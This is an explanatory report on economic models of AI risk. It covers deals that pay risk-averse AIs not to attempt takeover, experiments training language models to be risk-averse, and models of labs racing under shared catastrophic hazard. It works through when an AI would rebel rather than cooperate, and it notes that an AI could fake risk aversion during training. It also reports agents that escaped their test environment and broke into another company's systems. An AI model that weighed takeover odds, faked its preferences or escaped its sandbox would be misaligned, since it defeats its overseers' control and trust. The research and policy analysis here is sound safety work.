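An AI with this utility could still take risks on behalf of its employer. Forethought compares such an AI to a hedge fund trader who is careful with personal savings but takes larger risks with the fund's money because the bonus scheme rewards doing so.

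### Objections to the proposal

No payment will deter an AI from rebelling if it thinks a takeover is at least as likely to succeed as the payment is to arrive. An AI that is certain of receiving $800 would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 99.97%, but one that sees a 95% chance of being paid would rebel at any chance of success above 95%. Forethought accepts this limit and proposes making deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which can't be sure that an apparent opportunity to take over isn't a test. Those AIs could reveal their real goals or help make later ones safe.

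The AI may also doubt that its developers will pay. They control almost everything it sees, and they or their customers may have made it fake offers before. Forethought suggests paying real money from the start, reserving some channels for honest offers, and setting up charitable trusts that must honour the deals. Promises of small payments are easier to trust, because a developer can build a long record of keeping them and gains little by breaking its word. The same reasoning applies to outsiders who try to bribe the AI. Once offers exceed a few hundred dollars, the choice made by the AI with α = 0.01 depends almost entirely on who is more likely to pay.

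A harder case is an AI that needs resources to defend itself. Suppose it expects an enemy to destroy everything it values unless it wins a war. Small amounts of resources are then useless to it, but additional resources become extremely valuable near the amount it needs to win. The AI's utility from resources is convex in that range, even if its utility from its final goals is concave.

Forethought replies that money may limit the damage of a catastrophe even when it can't prevent one. In its example, there is a 20% risk of a catastrophe, which a successful takeover would prevent and a payment would soften. With the usual 50% chance that a takeover succeeds and 51% chance that a cooperating AI is paid, rebelling leaves a 10% risk of an unsoftened catastrophe and cooperating leaves 9.8%, so the AI cooperates. But the margin is narrow, and if the payment worked only half the time, cooperating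 would leave a 14.9% risk and the AI would rebel. The reply is convincing only where payments can buy protection.

But an AI that is too risk-averse may steal a small sum rather than cooperate for a larger, less certain payment. Forethought considers an AI that can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α = 0.01 it cooperates, but with α above about 0.07 it steals. Even with α = 0.01, it would steal if it had the same 99% chance of getting more than about $70. Offering a higher wage would hardly help, because a 51% chance of any amount is worth at most 51% of the AI's maximum utility. The developers would have to make payment more certain or theft more difficult.

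Forethought also argues that an AI may not reason its way out of preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, because the preference is consistent and repetition doesn't undermine it. An agent with this utility function that rejects a gamble once will also reject a thousand independent copies of it.

### How models treat risk now

Current language models don't have one clear attitude to risk. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) cites earlier studies in which models showed forms of risk aversion and a human-like dislike of losses. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared models trained to reason step by step with conversational ones. The reasoning models chose more rationally, and describing outcomes as gains or losses made little difference to their choices. The conversational models' choices changed with the wording and the order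 of the options. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues asked models to choose on behalf of different kinds of people. The models chose reasonably in simple cases but did worse in complex ones.

A deal is unreliable if it rests on preferences that change with the wording of the options. Consistent preferences don't guarantee a reliable deal either, because a perfectly rational agent can have concave, linear or convex utility.

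### Can training make an AI risk-averse?

Developers could describe risk aversion in the document that sets out how a model should behave, or train the model on examples of risk-averse choices. Forethought also proposes letting models choose between real payouts, such as $4 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, and spend what they win.

Its most ambitious method adds payments to ordinary reinforcement learning. Trainers set each payment so that the AI's intended utility is proportional to its reward. Suppose α is 0.01 and a reward of 1 should give a utility of 0.9. A reward of 0.5 then earns $60, and a reward of 1 earns $230. The payment is convex in the reward, which exactly offsets the concave utility. An AI that learns to get the highest average reward therefore learns to choose as if it had the intended utility function. The method needs tasks with more than two possible rewards, because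 with only two, every AI tries to get the higher one.

The main difficulty is that developers can train an AI on small gambles but not on a real chance to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion learned at small stakes carries over to astronomical ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on hypothetical choices with prizes of up to $100. Before training, the model chose the safer "cooperate" option in about 2% of the cases with astronomical stakes. This rose to about 70% with training on worked examples, 52% with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% with adjustments to the model's internal activity. They conclude that risk aversion doesn't yet carry over consistently enough to be a reliable safeguard.

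Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to make risk aversion part of a model's character. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained models to respond as if they could see the description. They tested the models on decisions in a different form, such as ones that required an action instead of an answer. On two Qwen models, the best-performing versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked examples and similar methods. On two of Google's Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. Dhoot and colleagues tried twelve descriptions on each model, so results for the best one may overstate how well the method works.

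The training also had side effects. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which could make deferred payment less attractive to them. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and rejected favourable gambles in every question designed to test for the right degree of risk aversion.

Forethought is cautiously optimistic because the AI doesn't need to follow the formula exactly, as long as it prefers the payments developers offer to the chances of takeover it actually gets. The AI may also learn risk aversion quickly. In an earlier experiment, 32 examples were enough to train OpenAI's GPT-4o to make risk-averse choices. But an AI that already wanted to take over could pretend to be risk-averse during training, and its correct choices between hypothetical sums wouldn't reveal the pretence.

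## Races in which progress carries a shared danger

In most of the contests described so far, a side that spent too much wasted only its own money. Developers of advanced AI may also endanger one another, because a catastrophe caused by one company's system would harm the careful companies too. A developer that speeds up takes customers from its rivals, and those rivals bear part of the added danger. The amount of danger they all accept then depends on how much a lead is worth.

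### How a steeper prize moves the stopping point

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms, each of which improves its technology at a constant speed until it stops for good. A firm's technology level is therefore the time it has spent in the race. Each firm earns a flow of profit that rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The danger of a disaster, which would permanently end both firms' profits, depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

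In one example, which Fudenberg and Koh call a score contest, a firm with technology xᵢ and a rival at xⱼ earns

A₀e^(βxᵢ) × e^(γxᵢ)/(e^(γxᵢ) + e^(γxⱼ)).

The first part is what the firm would earn with the whole market. It starts at A₀ and grows at the rate β as the firm's technology improves. The second part is the firm's market share, and γ measures how sensitive that share is to a lead. The *hazard*, or risk of disaster per unit of time, is λ₀e^(κT), where T is the more advanced technology level, λ₀ is the initial hazard and κ is its growth rate as T increases.

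Suppose the firms are level and one has just stopped. If the other continues for a short time d, its market grows by a fraction βd and its share by a fraction γd/2, so all its future profits rise by (β + γ/2)d. But it loses all of them with probability λd, where λ is the current hazard. It gains by continuing only while β + γ/2 is greater than the hazard, so the latest stopping point is

(1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀).

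Neither firm goes past this point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. The interest rate doesn't appear in the formula, since the gain and the loss both apply to all future profits.

The table uses β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2. The last column comes from summing the hazard up to the latest stopping point.

| γ | Market share with a lead of 1 | Latest stopping point | Chance of disaster by then |
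|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 73% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 88% | 4.7 | 94% |

If the firms could agree on a common stopping point, 1.0 would be best for both in every row, because together they always have the whole market. Any risk above 22% therefore comes from trying to take customers from each other.

The formula gives only an upper limit. The same model implies that the leading firm goes to at least 1.9 when γ is 1, and 1.6 when γ is 2. Fudenberg and Koh also derive an equilibrium in which one firm is expected to stop first. For moderate γ, both firms wait until the limit. When γ is above about 1.8, they stop at different times, both before the limit, so the 94% in the last row overstates the risk in that equilibrium.

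### Seeing a rival stop, and trusting it to

When a firm stops in secret, its rival does not hold back in response. Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler example in which both firms would stop at once if they could see each other. If news of a stop takes long enough to arrive, there is another equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. With their numbers, this equilibrium requires an average delay of more than 15 units of time, although a race would end in disaster after one unit on average. Stopping is attractive even when news is slow because a firm that survives keeps a stream of profit worth ten times its current annual rate, compared with about 1.2 times if both keep racing.

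Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. If news takes two units of time on average, the same numbers give three ranges:

- If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, both race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop at once or never stop.
- Above 17%, stopping becomes more likely. At 50%, two rational firms race for ever with a probability of at most 4%.

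Shortening the delay before firms learn that a rival has stopped can make it harder for them to stop, though shortening it further can help. Suppose there is an 8% chance that a rival is rational. With an average delay of three units, rational firms can both stop at once. With a delay of one unit, they can't, because each prefers to keep racing until it has seen the other stop. With a delay of half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will follow quickly. The percentages depend on the chosen numbers, but the example suggests that a little more monitoring doesn't always help.

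*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows developers to pause and start again, as real ones can. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop its technology. There is danger only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at the rate α with its own capability and shrinks at the rate β with its rival's.

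If both firms slow to the speed of safety research, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival keeps advancing. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, and the hazard is the same however far capability is ahead of safety. The two losses are then 0.5 and 1. If the hazard is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a permanent slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, racing at full speed and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria. Above 1, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. If safety research speeds up, raising g to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so the firms will slow down for a much smaller danger.

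Secrecy also matters, since developers use models internally before they release them. Suppose the hazard is 0.8 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. A mutual slowdown then holds only if each firm finds out within 0.35 units of time that the other has sped up. In that time, a firm that cheated could build a lead that raises its profit by about 42%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten the delay in detection.

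### More developers, more danger

A third rival makes restraint harder. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several labs during a "takeoff" period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Delay gives safety research more time, which reduces the total hazard. Three labs bound by a common rule would accept another month's delay if it reduced the hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the postponed income. A lab acting alone would require a reduction of 8.25 points. Its requirement rises to 0.75 points because it bears only a third of the hazard it adds, and the chance of winning the prize adds the other 7.5.

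| Gan's scenario | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, arrival date half as important to winning | 29 months | 49% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

These figures don't measure how dangerous AI is. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 4%. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that three labs choose to spend half their compute on research, and so assumes the race that the calculation is meant to explain. Under the common rule, labs spend just 0.06% of their compute on improving capability, and it is hard to imagine any company accepting that. If the rule can delay the end of takeoff by at most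 a year, the risk falls only to 47%.

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own compute. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed amount of resources among firms, which spend them on speed or safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) Adding firms still increases both speed and risk, because each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

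In their model, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that a firm will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make development safer when the number of firms is below the critical level, because firms spend some of them on safety, but above it they make development more dangerous.

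Competition can also delay a risky product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also wait too long to learn from their rivals' experiments.

### One winner or several

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better to race whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how the answer depends on how much better it is to win than to lose. In their model, two states can each pause or race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost all economically relevant work. A safe win is worth 1, and an uncontrolled system causes a loss of C. The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0, where losing is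 as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

In a simplified version with two equal states, if both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later and an expected payoff of 1 − W/2. A state that breaks the pause is certain to win the race, but its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. The pause therefore holds if C is at least W/0.3 − 1. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), the loss from a catastrophe must be at least 2.3 times the value of winning. At W = 0.7 it must be at least 1.3 times that value, and at W = 0.3 or less, any loss is enough. But a state whose rival is already racing still does better to race, so each needs to trust the other to pause.

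Roussel and colleagues' full model also covers unequal states. The temptation to race is strongest when the states are nearly level. If one is far ahead, it may pause while the other cuts corners in the hope of overtaking it. The researchers argue that a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes opinion polls and open letters, which show concern but not how much advantage a government would give up.

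Other models are bleaker. RAND's mathematical model of the international race suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), greater danger widens the range of conditions in which rivals race. This result depends on the assumption that the winner gets a huge prize and the others get almost nothing. If a loser expects nothing even without a disaster, a side that stops while its rival continues has nothing to protect, so even a 1% chance of surviving as the winner is better than stopping. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a firm that stops keeps customers and profits, which a disaster would destroy.

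The frequent changes of leader described earlier suggest that AI development has had several winners so far. That gives some reason to hope that developers will show restraint, but it would give little if AI-assisted research made one developer's lead permanent. Developers could start to sprint just because they believed this would happen, even if they were wrong.

Greater danger can also prolong a race with several winners if the danger continues after everyone stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms then compare the growth rate of their profits with λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the hazard, λ′ is the rate at which it rises and r is the interest rate. A high but constant hazard gives them no reason to stop, because they face it anyway. In the earlier example with γ = 1, profits grow at a rate of 0.8 when the firms are level, while this fraction never exceeds 0.4, so under this rule they would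 never stop.

The models also differ on whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which knowing too much about a rival's progress increases the danger. In that model, each team decides only once how much safety to sacrifice, so a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by cutting corners. Equal rivals in a highly decisive contest have the most reason to do so. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms keep making decisions, and a firm that can see its rival slowing down can slow down too. Publishing capabilities is therefore safer when developers can also show that they are slowing down.

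### Changing the incentives

**Sharing gains** reduces the reward for a lead. In the score contest with γ = 1, if the firms pool half their profits and divide the pool equally, the point at which a firm no longer gains by continuing alone falls from 3.5 to 2.2, and the chance of disaster by then falls from 78% to 50%. Pooling about 77% of profits would lower that point to 1.0, which is best for both firms. If they pooled everything, each would get only half the benefit of its own progress and would stop immediately, which is too early.

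Labs could share knowledge instead of money. Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, labs would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Under a **windfall clause**, a company promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. If the company gave away half of all its profits, the stopping point in the score contest wouldn't move, because a 10% rise in profit would still raise what it kept by 10%. If it instead gave away half of everything above a threshold, and earned three times that threshold, a 10% rise in profit would add only 7.5% to what it kept, so it would have less reason to continue. Giving the money to rivals would further weaken the incentive to race, because a loser would share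 the winner's profits. The promise also has to be enforceable against a company that may by then be extremely powerful.

**Higher compute prices** have a less certain effect, because safety research needs chips too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result implies that restricting resources could increase risk when there are few firms. A charge on capability research alone would avoid that problem, but might cause little delay. In Gan's model, halving the share of compute that labs devote to capability research lengthens takeoff from 18 months to only 22, because the stock of chips keeps growing.

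Governments could also **subsidise a cautious leader**. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety first could make private firms more careful, and that a firm can slow its rivals by committing credibly to caution. Gan is less optimistic about one lab acting alone. If one of three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others cut the share of compute they spend on research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. A subsidy spent on speed would be even worse if it left a desperate rival close behind.

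**Consolidation** reduces risk in both models. If Gan's three labs merged, the combined lab would have no rival to beat and would bear all the hazard it added, so it would move at the pace of the common rule. But the merger could also do very great harm. Customers would lose the competition that keeps prices down, and one company would hold a great deal of economic and political power. Society would also rely on that company alone to judge safety. Neither model gives much weight to these losses. UChicago Harris reports the researchers' view that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation, and Gan leaves consumers' gains out of the calculation. The results are a reason to consider fewer frontier developers, but they don't establish that a monopoly would be better overall.

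**Verified joint stopping** addresses the race more directly and lets the companies remain separate. Inspectors must be able to detect secret training quickly, and companies must expect a response if one of them cheats. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* warns that verification may slow the development phase but become unstable near the end, when one side can abandon the agreement and win. It also proposes making developers liable for harm, which could deter unsafe deployment. Gan notes that joint rules on research speed raise questions under competition law, although limiting research is different from agreeing to fix prices.

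### The calls to slow down in 2026

The heads of leading AI companies have described a situation much like the middle range in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each firm would slow down if the others did. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that all the main companies' chief executives want to "disarm" but that investors would remove anyone who did so alone (Fortune, 2026).

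Calls to pace AI development grew in the second half of the year. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to do so. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. By then, OpenAI had paused part of its development after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace frontier development, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support.

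Such statements are weak evidence of what a company would do if its rivals stopped, because a company gives up little by making them. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may want common rules because these would relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics suspect instead that firms want regulation because it would protect the companies already in the lead.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by speeding up. Even if it led every lab to raise safety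 research from 5% of compute to 25%, the risk in Gan's model would fall only from 75% to 54%, because labs would also put more compute into capability research.

This conclusion rests partly on the model's assumption that labs are free to choose their speed whatever an auditor finds. A real auditor might persuade a board to delay a dangerous model. Auditors could also help companies trust one another by reporting how fast each was moving, but the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results.
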